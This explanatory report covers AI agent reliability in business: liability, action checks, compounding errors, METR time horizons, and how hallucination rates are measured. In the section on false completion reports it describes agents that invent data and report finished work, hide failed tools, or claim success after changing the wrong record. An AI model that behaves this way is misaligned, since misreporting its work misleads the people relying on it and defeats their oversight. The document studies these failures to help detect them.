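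The decision is a weak precedent. It does not come from a court, as Business Law Today notes, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it low-level and "rather superficially analyzed" in a message to other lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Hedley, 2024). But it is hard to dispute its central point that a company that chooses to answer customers through a machine can check the answers more easily than the customers can.

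California has since made part of this reasoning law. Under Assembly Bill 316, in effect since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defenses, such as that the customer was partly at fault.

A 2025 Georgia ruling suggests that warnings may limit a company's liability for what its agent says. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT told a journalist that the host had embezzled money. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong and the journalist had not believed the claim. Defamation law differs from the law on careless statements to customers, so the ruling is only indirectly relevant. A prominent warning might make it harder for a customer to argue that relying on an agent was reasonable,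 but if the warning tells customers not to trust the agent's prices, the company has little reason to let the agent quote them.

*Moffatt* also concerned a statement of existing policy, and an agent's unauthorized purchase raises a different question. A supplier that receives an order from the café's usual account has no reason to suspect a problem, so an internal spending limit that the supplier has never seen may not release the café from paying for the eggs.

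### Checking actions before they run

A company may have to pay for what its agent does, so it makes sense to restrict the agent's actions. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) describes a system that gives the model a fixed list of actions, such as "create client" or "update phone number". Each action has required fields and rules about who may use it. The model proposes an action, and ordinary software checks the proposal before the company's application carries it out. Some actions also require the user's confirmation.

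The system was tested in an application for managing clients, on 25 tasks designed mostly to provoke errors. With all the checks on, the agent completed 23 tasks and made no unsafe changes. With the new checks off, it completed 17 and changed the wrong client's data in two cases. The application's own permission checks stayed on in both versions and stopped several other mistakes.

In one task, a user asked the agent to update John's phone number, but the records contained three clients named John. With the new checks on, the system listed all three and asked which one the user meant. With them off, the model picked the wrong John and reported success. The permission checks could not catch this error because the user was allowed to edit any of the three. The new checks led to a question in only three of the four ambiguous tasks.

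The checks also helped the agent finish its work. When a user asked it to create a client without giving an email address or phone number, the software listed the missing fields, and the agent asked for them. Without that message, the agent saw only that the action had failed, and it guessed values before succeeding on the third attempt. A required field can therefore prompt the agent to ask for missing information if the software rejects guesses, but most checks would accept a made-up phone number with the right number of digits.

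Sohail and Haider evaluated their own system and ran each task only once, so the difference between 23 and 17 is a rough indication. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer bad proposals. But the permission checks don't depend on the model, because even an agent that makes many mistakes cannot carry out an action the software never offers it.

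The wholesaler could define an action called "confirm delivery" that requires a part number, a quantity and a date. Before running the action, the software would subtract the reserved units from those on the shelf, find 320 available, and reject an order for 400. This works only if somebody has connected the order book to the software. Otherwise the check would compare 400 with the 520 units on the shelf and approve the order, as the agent did.

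Even with the order book connected, the agent could make the same promise in an email. Sending email is also a predefined action, and the software can check that the message has a valid recipient and some text, but those checks don't show whether the text is true. The customer who reads "Yes, we can deliver 400 units by Friday" doesn't know that no delivery exists in the system. Sohail and Haider treat controls on what an agent says as a separate layer that complements theirs.

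The wholesaler could narrow this gap by having software write the riskiest sentences, those that state the quantity, price and date, from the result of the check. The agent would write the rest. A filter could also hold back any email that contained a figure without a matching check. But the filter would miss assurances without figures, such as "you'll have no trouble getting those this week", which a customer might still rely on.

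### Human approval

In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius had no access to a payment page, so a person had to complete every purchase. A human approver can recognize and stop an absurd or unaffordable order even if nobody thought to prohibit it. An approver familiar with the kitchen would probably have stopped the egg order.

| What the wholesaler's agent does | Predefined actions with checks | Human approval of purchases |
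|---|---|---|
| Orders 40,000 bearings instead of 400 | Stopped if the order exceeds a set limit | Stopped if the approver reads the quantity |
| Orders a part that no customer needs | Usually passes | Stopped if the approver knows what customers need |
| Reserves stock for the wrong one of two customers with similar names | Stopped if the check asks which one | Never reaches the approver |
| Emails a customer the wrong return period | Passes | Never reaches the approver |

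People also approve agents' mistakes without noticing them. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes how, in November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs he had not asked for. His shopping agent had put four cartons of 18 in the cart, and Smith checked out without noticing. This was a household order, but an office manager who approves fifty carts a day is at least as likely to miss an unwanted item.

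A more basic limit of purchase approval is that most commitments to customers are not purchases. A human buyer controlled what Claudius spent, but Claudius could still quote a price, offer a wage or promise a delivery date in a message. Willison wants the operators of such experiments to review every outgoing action that affects other people, which would include emails to customers and suppliers.

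Having a salesperson review every message would catch more false sentences. If each review costs the wholesaler $2, the same as a question to a salesperson, it is also worthwhile only when the agent is wrong in more than one in 50 messages. If the salesperson notices only half of the errors, the agent must be wrong in more than one in 25 for the review to be worthwhile. The wholesaler could save money by reviewing only messages that contain a price, a date or a promise.

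The reviewer also needs better information than the agent had. A manager who checks the promise against the stock record will see 520 units on the shelf and approve the email, but a salesperson who keeps the order book will remember the 200 reserved bearings and stop it.

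## Errors over many steps and false reports of finished work

The wholesaler's agent needed only a few steps to promise 400 bearings, but companies also give agents much longer jobs. Suppose the agent has to prepare the yearly order from an overseas factory, which takes 100 steps. It adds up a year of sales, subtracts the stock on hand, converts the result into the factory's pack sizes, checks the prices and fills in the customs forms. Most steps use results from earlier ones, so one bad step can spoil the order.

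### How small error rates add up

Suppose each step has a 99% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another. The chance that all 100 steps are right is then 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the agent would get almost two-thirds of orders wrong.

Catching errors makes a large difference. If *e* is the chance of an error at each step, *r* is the fraction of errors that the agent or its software catches and repairs, and *n* is the number of steps, then

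chance of success = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*

If 1% of steps contain an error (*e*) and 80% of those errors are corrected (*r*), only 0.2% of steps leave an error behind. Over 100 steps, this raises the chance of a correct order from 37% to about 82%.

| Chance that a step leaves an error | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.2% (1%, with four in five errors repaired) | 98% | 94% | 82% |
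| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The calculation applies only when one bad step ruins the whole job. If the agent answers 100 separate emails and gets one wrong, the other 99 customers still have correct answers. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, makes the same distinction. It counts 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one.

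### How success falls with task length

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It pays professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to math puzzles, writes the curve as

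chance of success = *σ*(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *β* sets how steeply success falls as *t* grows, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty by human time, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

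In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's latest results. The best public models reached a horizon of about 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about one hour for the best models of March 2025. The horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A 27-hour horizon means the model will probably fail half of all 27-hour tasks. Few businesses would accept that, so METR's 80% horizon, which is much shorter, is more useful to them. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. If the same ratio held for a model with a 27-hour horizon, its 80% horizon would be about five hours, but that is only a rough guess based on an older model.

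METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve through the two published points gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. This estimate goes far beyond what the data can support, but it shows how quickly tasks must get shorter as the required reliability rises.

Even at a 50% success rate, the exact horizons are uncertain. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could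 be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The recalculation hardly changed the doubling time.

Business tasks also differ from METR's, which are self-contained and have success criteria that software can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. The November update added some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

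Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is very large. Naam compares models' horizons at 80% success on internal tasks at OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models based on METR's chart and a general index of AI ability. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The estimates are not METR measurements, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible, so the ratios could be too high. Still, the ratios are a good reason for a wholesaler not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can handle a day of the wholesaler's office work.

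### Whether errors are independent

If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, doubling a task's length would square the agent's chance of success. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* calls a version of this idea Hypothesis P. METR's curve for GPT-5 has a different shape from the one this idea predicts.

| Human time for the task | Success with a constant error rate | Success on GPT-5's curve |
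|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours | 6% | 24% |

GPT-5 fails more short tasks than a constant error rate would predict, and its curve implies that it finishes more long ones. The 9-hour figure depends partly on the type of curve METR chose, so it is weak evidence by itself.

Repeated runs of the same task are better evidence. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an even chance of success, all six runs would succeed on only one task in 64, and all six would fail equally rarely. So most of the failures come from particular tasks that the model cannot do, and fewer come from bad luck along the way.

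A newer model showed a similar pattern on longer tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a member of METR's staff, covers 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and ten some of the time, and it never solved the other five.

A task's length is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming how difficulty depends on the time a task takes people. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models, whereas a constant error rate per minute would make a 30-minute task about ten times as risky as a 3-minute one.

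This clustering affects how many of the wholesaler's orders fail. Suppose the agent makes no errors on nine orders in ten, and the tenth includes a badly scanned price list that leads to errors in 10% of its steps. The average is still one error per 100 steps, but about 90% of the orders come out right, compared with the 37% calculated for independent steps. The wholesaler therefore cannot use the average error rate per step to predict how many orders will fail, and has to count failures over complete runs. Clustering also makes some failures easier to prevent, because a person can take over every order with a scanned list, though running the agent again on those orders would achieve little.

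Errors also spread within a run. In an example from AgentHallu, a collection of faulty agent runs, an agent misidentifies three regions in its first step, passes the mistake to a Python program and gets a wrong answer. Suppose the wholesaler's agent reads a pack size as 10 instead of 100 in its third step. It then orders ten times as many packs as needed. The order value, shipping weight and customs form all agree, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

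Agents do recover from some errors, particularly when the software rejects their action. A made-up part number produces an error message, and the agent can search again, but the wrong pack size produces no message because the factory will sell that quantity. The figure of four in five errors repaired may therefore be realistic for steps where the software rejects mistakes and far too high for the others. An inexpensive improvement is to make the software reject more actions, such as any order more than three times as large as last year's.

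### Information lost during a run

On a long job, an agent can also lose information when the harness summarizes older parts of the context. Suppose the agent notes early in the factory order, "520 bearings on the shelf, reservations not yet subtracted". A later summary shortens this to "520 bearings in stock". The figure is still correct, but the warning is gone, and the agent can't tell from the new context that there ever was one. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping the warning, it would survive ten summaries only about 60% of the time.

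Storing notes outside the context avoids this loss only if the agent looks at them. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market, wrote an attendance policy for its staff and then lost track of it. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. For months Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but it took no action under the worker's contract. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna found the policy and recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

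The policy was in Luna's memory all along, so more storage would not have helped. Luna had no reason to search for a rule that its context no longer mentioned. The day after the shop opened, Luna had also lost the staff schedule, but it noticed at once because it needed someone to work that day. It emailed every employee to ask who could come in. An agent is much more likely to notice missing information when the next step requires it.

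Forgetting may not fully explain the delay. In one instruction, Andon Labs pointed Luna to the policy and asked whether the worker should stay, so Luna may have been avoiding dismissals until somebody raised the question. Andon Labs could have separated the two causes by putting the policy back into Luna's context without mentioning the worker.

People lose track of instructions too, but they often reread them partway through a task, especially a long one. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) observed this rereading when they recorded people and agents doing the same office tasks. A company can program the harness to bring instructions back when they are needed. For example, the harness could add the attendance policy to the context whenever a worker clocks in late, so that the agent doesn't have to remember that a policy exists.

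### Finding the step that went wrong

When a factory order is wrong, the wholesaler needs to know which of the 100 steps caused it. Reading the record takes a person a long time, so a company might ask another model to do it. Liu and colleagues built AgentHallu to test how well models do this. It contains 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, 443 with a wrong final answer and 250 with a right one. The runs average 7.6 steps and come mostly from agents using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025.

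For each failed run, human annotators marked the earliest step that, if corrected, would have led to the right answer. Liu and colleagues then asked 13 models to find that step. The table gives the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, and the average for the five proprietary models. Those five, all from 2025, were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

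| Category | What went wrong | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The agent starts from a false fact or divides up the task badly | 25.4% | 26.9% |
| Retrieval | It searches for the wrong thing, finds wrong material or misstates it | 45.1% | 34.6% |
| Reasoning | It draws a wrong conclusion or miscalculates | 64.4% | 54.9% |
| Human interaction | It relies on incorrect information from the user | 50.7% | 47.9% |
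| Tool use | It skips a tool, picks the wrong one or gives it wrong values | 14.6% | 11.6% |
| All | | 41.1% | 35.7% |

On tool use, the models did little better than random guessing, which would pick the right step 8.7% of the time. This matters to businesses because their agents place orders and change records through tool calls. Liu and colleagues suggest that tool errors are hard to find because the judge has to work out the state of a system at each step, which takes more than noticing a false sentence. Human annotators, who had the correct answers, agreed on the faulty step more often in tool-use tasks than in any other field, so the records probably contained evidence that the models failed to use.

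Longer runs were harder to diagnose. For three of the models, average accuracy fell from 29.9% on runs of up to five steps to 11.4% on runs of 11 or more. The wholesaler's order, by comparison, has 100 steps. Showing GPT-5 the run one step at a time raised its accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7% but used more than three times as much text.

The models also struggled to tell whether a run had failed. GPT-5 was right in 70.6% of cases, while a judge that called every run a failure would have scored 63.9%. Liu and colleagues deliberately kept the cases hard by removing every run on which four judge models fully agreed. They also removed runs that stopped without an answer. The share of failures among the remaining runs, 443 of 693, is therefore not a measure of how often agents fail in general. A current model would probably find more of the faulty steps than these did.

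### False completion reports

An agent makes a false completion report when it says it did something it did not do, or that a task succeeded when it failed. For example, it might say "I have sent the order to the factory" when it has not, or "The order is complete" when 12 of the 80 product lines are missing. If it instead says "I have entered 68 lines and could not read the other 12", it is honestly reporting an unfinished job.

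Some of these reports are not hallucinations. Suppose the agent sends the order, the email system returns "sent", and the message then gets stuck on a server. The agent's report that the factory has the order is false, but the "sent" status was good evidence for it. Waiting for the factory's confirmation would prevent this error.

Invented intermediate data is harder to spot because the agent makes up facts that a later step needs, carries on, and still produces the file it promised. Wang and colleagues saw this when they compared agents with human freelancers on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired 48 freelancers and recorded 64 runs by four agents (ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands agent with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4). The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', although most of their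 runs continued to the end of the task.

In one task, an agent had to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet. It could not extract them, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered a finished spreadsheet. It never mentioned this in its written reasoning. The researchers also used a model to summarize each step of the agents' work, but the summaries often repeated the user's instruction. A step might be summarized as extracting data from five receipts when the agent had made up five entries, so a manager skimming the log would see nothing wrong.

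In another task, an agent had trouble reading company reports that the user had supplied as PDFs, so it searched the web for the companies' reports and used those instead. Listed companies publish their annual reports, so the replacements might well have contained the right figures. But a wholesaler's private sales records are not online, and an agent that searched for them would either find nothing or use another company's numbers.

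These agents are more than a year old, and models have since become better at reading images, so today's agents would probably read those bills. But they still encounter files they cannot open and tools that fail. When OpenAI tested models with an unavailable search tool, GPT-6 Astra hid the problem far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding a problem is not quite the same as falsely claiming success, but either could mislead a customer.

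The most direct way to catch a false completion report is to check the records instead of the report. Pysklo and colleagues score agents this way in Agent-Diff. Their software compares copies of the database taken before and after each run. The run passes only if every required change is there and nothing else has changed, apart from details such as timestamps. An agent that says it deleted a misfiled document fails if the document is still there or if it also deleted another document by accident.

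This works in a test because the designers know in advance what should change. The wholesaler seldom knows this in daily use, but it can check narrower claims. If the agent writes "I have reserved 320 bearings", software can look for a new reservation of 320 in the order book before the email goes out. The invented spreadsheet would pass this kind of check because the file exists and contains numbers. To catch it, somebody would have to compare a few of the figures with the original bills.

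### Mistakes or learned behavior

A false completion report could be an ordinary mistake, such as misreading an error message or summarizing "tried to send the order" as "sent the order". It could also be a habit from training. Wang and colleagues suspect that some training methods reward a model for producing a final output without checking how the model produced it. An invented spreadsheet would then earn the same reward as a real one, and more than an honest admission that the bills were unreadable. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive for test questions, where guessing scores better than answering "I don't know".

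When the researchers gave the agent a description of how people had done the bill task, it opened the bills one at a time, copied the figures and completed the task correctly. So it could read the bills, and had earlier made up the numbers without trying the method that worked. This could reflect a habit of always delivering something, even if it had to be invented, or a simple failure to think of a better method, followed by an ordinary hallucination.

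A first step in separating these explanations could be to compare how often agents report failed tasks as successes and successful tasks as failures. An agent that merely loses track should sometimes report that a finished task has failed. If agents call 20% of their failed tasks successes but only 1% of their successful tasks failures, losing track alone is unlikely to explain the gap. It would not prove that rewards are the cause, however, because people write far more about finished work than about failures, and a model might learn the pattern from that text.

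Another approach is to question the agent at the end of the run, while the record is still in its context. If it reported success but correctly answers "Could you read all the bills?", it had the information and left it out of its report. If it still says it read them all, it is more likely that a result was lost or misread.

The best evidence would come from training two copies of one model, rewarding the first for any finished file and the second only for files with correct figures or for an honest report of failure. If the first copy then invented data much more often on new tasks, the difference in reward would be the cause. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra suggests that developers can change this behavior, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell which change was responsible.

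The cause affects which fixes will last. Clearer error messages and better notes should reduce mistakes, but would do less against a habit that training has rewarded. The wholesaler could run a trial before it hands over the factory order. It could give the agent 40 jobs, replace a necessary file with an unreadable one in half of them, and count how many of those 20 the agent reports as finished. It should then repeat the trial with an added instruction that a clear report of what is missing counts as a completed job. If the false reports nearly disappear, the agent could tell all along that the file was unreadable.

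## What an error rate measures

In the trial with unreadable files, the wholesaler would divide the number of false reports by the 20 jobs that lacked a file. Dividing by all 40 jobs would halve the rate, even though the agent had behaved the same way. Published error rates also depend on which total is used, and several rates with different totals are called the "hallucination rate".

### Five rates from one log

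Suppose the wholesaler's agent handles 1,000 conversations in a month, each with one question. It answers 840 correctly, gives 60 answers with at least one false claim, and abstains on the other 100. A salesperson splits the 900 answers into 4,500 factual claims and finds that 75 are false. In 12 of the 60 conversations with a false claim, the agent also makes a wrong commitment, such as a discount it had no authority to give.

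| What the wholesaler counts | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75 false claims | 4,500 claims | 1.7% |
| 60 answers with a false claim | 900 answers | 6.7% |
| 60 conversations with a false claim | 1,000 conversations | 6.0% |
| 12 conversations with a wrong commitment | 1,000 conversations | 1.2% |
| 60 answers with a false claim | 160 conversations without a correct answer | 37.5% |

The 160 in the last row combines the 60 wrong answers and the 100 abstentions. All five rates are accurate, so the agent's vendor could advertise 1.7% while a competitor quoted 37.5% for the same agent.

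The rate per claim is lower than the rate per answer because an average answer contains five claims, and one false claim makes the whole answer wrong. The rate per claim also falls when answers get longer. If the agent added five true but useless claims to every answer, the rate would drop to 0.8%, but just as many customers would be misinformed.

The 1.2% is a share of all conversations, including those in which the agent made no commitments. If the agent made commitments in only 120 conversations, it got 10% of those wrong. The 1.2% helps the wholesaler predict next month's losses, but the 10% is more useful for deciding whether the agent should make commitments at all.

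### Rival definitions of the hallucination rate

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions, which gives 6% for this log. It separately reports the error rate among answered questions, which is 6.7% here. Multiplying that rate by the coverage, the share of questions answered (90% here), gives the 6%. An agent can lower its error rate among answered questions by declining the hard ones, so that rate means little without the coverage.

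Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations, ranks models by how faithfully they summarize documents. It divides the number of summaries its detector flags by the number the model wrote, which corresponds to the 6.7%. Refusals don't count toward either number, so Vectara also publishes each model's answer rate.

The hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience* corresponds to the 37.5%:

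hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Here *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partially correct answers and *a* the number of abstentions. The log has no partially correct answers, so the rate is 60/(0 + 60 + 100). *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare agents, similarly divides by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. This kind of rate measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, not how often a user gets a wrong answer.

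This error rate can rise when an agent improves. If an update let the wholesaler's agent correctly answer 60 of the 100 questions it used to decline, it would still give 60 wrong answers. But the number of conversations without a correct answer would fall from 160 to 100, so the rate would rise from 37.5% to 60%.

Claude Fable 5.1 shows part of this effect. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 72.6% for the model, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. By the formula, wrong answers rose only from about 22% to 24% of all questions, and right answers rose about as much, from 65.4% to 67.2%. Conversely, a model that knows little can have a low rate if it usually declines to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 8%.

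*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines a hallucination differently, as any answer given when the model should have abstained. In one of its tests, the model should decline all 100 questions because it receives no supporting material, so even a true answer counts as a hallucination. To calculate this rate, the wholesaler would have to check which of the 1,000 questions could be answered from its records.

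In *How to measure and control AI hallucinations in customer support*, Bejgui counts answers that faithfully repeat an outdated article as content errors rather than hallucinations. Bejgui works for CoSupport AI, which sells AI support agents. If 20 of the 60 wrong answers in the log faithfully repeated outdated pages, the hallucination rate would be 40 in 900, or 4.4%.

### Why published rates cannot be compared

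GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a hallucination rate of 81% on AA-Omniscience at its high reasoning setting and somewhat over 10% on Vectara's leaderboard. Part of the difference is that the two rates are percentages of different things. The AA-Omniscience rate covers only the questions that a model didn't answer correctly. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the other 61%, which is about 49% of all questions.

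The 49% still isn't comparable with Vectara's figure, because the tests measure different skills. In AA-Omniscience, the model answers hard questions from memory, without documents or tools, and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. In Vectara's test, the model receives a document and may use nothing else. Adding a true fact from memory therefore breaks the rules of Vectara's test, even though AA-Omniscience rewards the model for knowing such facts.

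Error rates from different versions of the same test aren't comparable. Vectara replaced the articles in its test with longer and harder ones, and the rates rose. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell even though the models hadn't changed.

### Repeated trials

An average success rate does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. An agent with an 80% success rate might have an 80% chance of succeeding on every task, or it might always succeed on 80% of tasks and always fail on the rest.

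*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a measure called pass^k to separate such cases. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* runs of the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the *k* runs succeeds.

| | One run | All four runs (pass^4) | At least one of four (pass@4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 41% | 99.8% |
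| Agent B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Agent A's 41% is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8. Agent B is easier to manage because a person can take over the tasks it fails. Agent A would be the better choice if software could recognize a good result and discard the others, as it often can with computer code. But software can't take back an email that a customer has already read.

A tester has to estimate an agent's true chance of success on a task from a limited number of runs. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. With 16 successes in 20 runs and *k* = 4, the estimate is 1,820/4,845, or 38%. Raising the observed 80% to the fourth power gives 41%. That method is too high on average because lucky samples raise the result more than unlucky ones lower it.

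The estimate assumes that one run does not affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this is true only if earlier runs change nothing for later ones. If the first run reserves all 320 free bearings and nobody resets the order book, the second run will find none.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 simulated business tasks 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%. Their pass^20 scores, which measure the share of tasks completed in all 20 runs, were much further apart, at 47.5% and 17.6%. If every task had been equally hard, both pass^20 scores would have been close to zero. Both models are therefore dependable on some of the tasks, and Opus 5 is dependable on many more than Kimi-K3.

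Pass^k matters most for recurring work, such as a weekly stock order. If 1,000 customers each bring a different task once, agents A and B will each fail about 200 tasks.

### Weighting errors by cost

Some of the 60 wrong answers in the log cost much more than others. If a salesperson can correct 48 of them for $2 each and the 12 wrong commitments cost $90 each, the total is $1,176, or $1.18 per conversation, and the commitments account for 92% of it. Preventing half of the wrong commitments would save $540, compared with $48 for half of the minor errors.

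A company that doesn't know what its agent's errors cost can weight them with points. Bejgui suggests 1 point for a minor error, 3 for one involving money and 10 for one involving law or safety. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) weight violations of an agent's rules at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity. They multiply the probability of a violation by the average weight of the violations.

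Both scales would understate the wholesaler's problem. Even with the top weight of 1, the wrong commitments would make up 43% of the points on Bejgui's scale and 50% on Rabanser and colleagues' scale. The wholesaler should weight errors by their dollar cost if it can estimate that cost.

Averages also hide the risk of rare, very expensive errors. If one of the 12 wrong commitments had cost $40,000 instead of $90, the average would have been $41 per conversation instead of $1.18, but the average from a month without such an error would not show that one was possible. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate requirement. The wholesaler could similarly report the average alongside a list of every error that cost more than, say, $1,000.

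The cost per success also depends on which expenses the company counts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* divides all costs, including failed attempts, recovery and review, by the number of successes. If the agent costs 50 cents per conversation and having a salesperson review each one costs $2, the wholesaler pays $2,500 for 1,000 conversations. With 840 correct answers, that comes to $2.98 per correct answer.

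### Mistakes by automated graders

Reading 900 answers takes a person days, so companies and researchers often use a model as the grader. Vectara uses its own detector, and the original AA-Omniscience study used a Gemini model, but these graders also make mistakes.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested such graders on four collections of summaries that people had already checked. Several of them work at Vectara. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries caught and the share of good ones passed. Guessing would score 50%, and none of the existing methods averaged above 78%. The open version of Vectara's detector averaged 66% when it judged whole summaries, but the current leaderboard uses a commercial version.

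Tamber and colleagues' method, FaithJudge, did better. It shows the grader other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. On a collection chosen to be difficult, it caught 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries, a catch rate of 81.3%, and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 13.3%.

With those rates, a grader would catch about 49 of the 60 wrong answers in the wholesaler's log and flag about 112 of the 840 right ones. The reported error rate would be 18% instead of 6.7%, and most of the flagged answers would be correct. Ordinary answers are probably easier to grade than the ones in this collection, but even a modest false-alarm rate can inflate the reported error rate when right answers far outnumber wrong ones.

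Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Written for error rates, it is

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the log, this is (17.83% − 13.30%)/(81.31% − 13.30%), which gives 6.7% again.

The company has to estimate the grader's two rates from a sample that people have also graded. If that sample contains only 203 right answers, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 9% to 19%, and the corrected error rate from zero to about 12%. The wholesaler's agent gets most answers right, so reviewers should spend most of their time on right answers, where they can measure the false-alarm rate.

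The correction can also mislead when a company compares two agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines graders that make different mistakes on different models. Suppose a new agent is exactly as accurate as the old one but writes in a style that raises the grader's false-alarm rate to 16%. If the wholesaler still corrects with the old rate of 13.3%, the new agent's error rate will appear to be about 10%.

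### Errors nobody notices

Unlike a test, a live log does not include the right answers. The wholesaler knows about all 60 wrong answers only because a salesperson checked every conversation. If it had counted only complaints and 15 customers had complained, it would have reported an error rate of 1.5%.

Many errors also don't show up in software messages. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally, after the agent had made changes that the software accepted. For example, an agent might update the wrong customer's record and report success.

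Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they missed by checking the same conversations separately. If one finds 40 wrong answers, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, then the first reviewer caught two-thirds of the errors the second found. If the first also caught two-thirds of all the errors, there are about 60 in total, including about 10 that neither reviewer found. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to spot. For example, two reviewers who rely on the same incorrect stock record would both approve an agent's false promise of 400 bearings.

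Reviewing only risky conversations distorts the rate in the other direction. Suppose the wholesaler reviews all 120 conversations with a commitment and a random tenth of the other 880, and finds 12 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. Dividing the 17 errors by the 208 conversations reviewed gives 8.2%. But each error in the second group stands for ten, so the better estimate is 62 errors in 1,000 conversations, or 6.2%.

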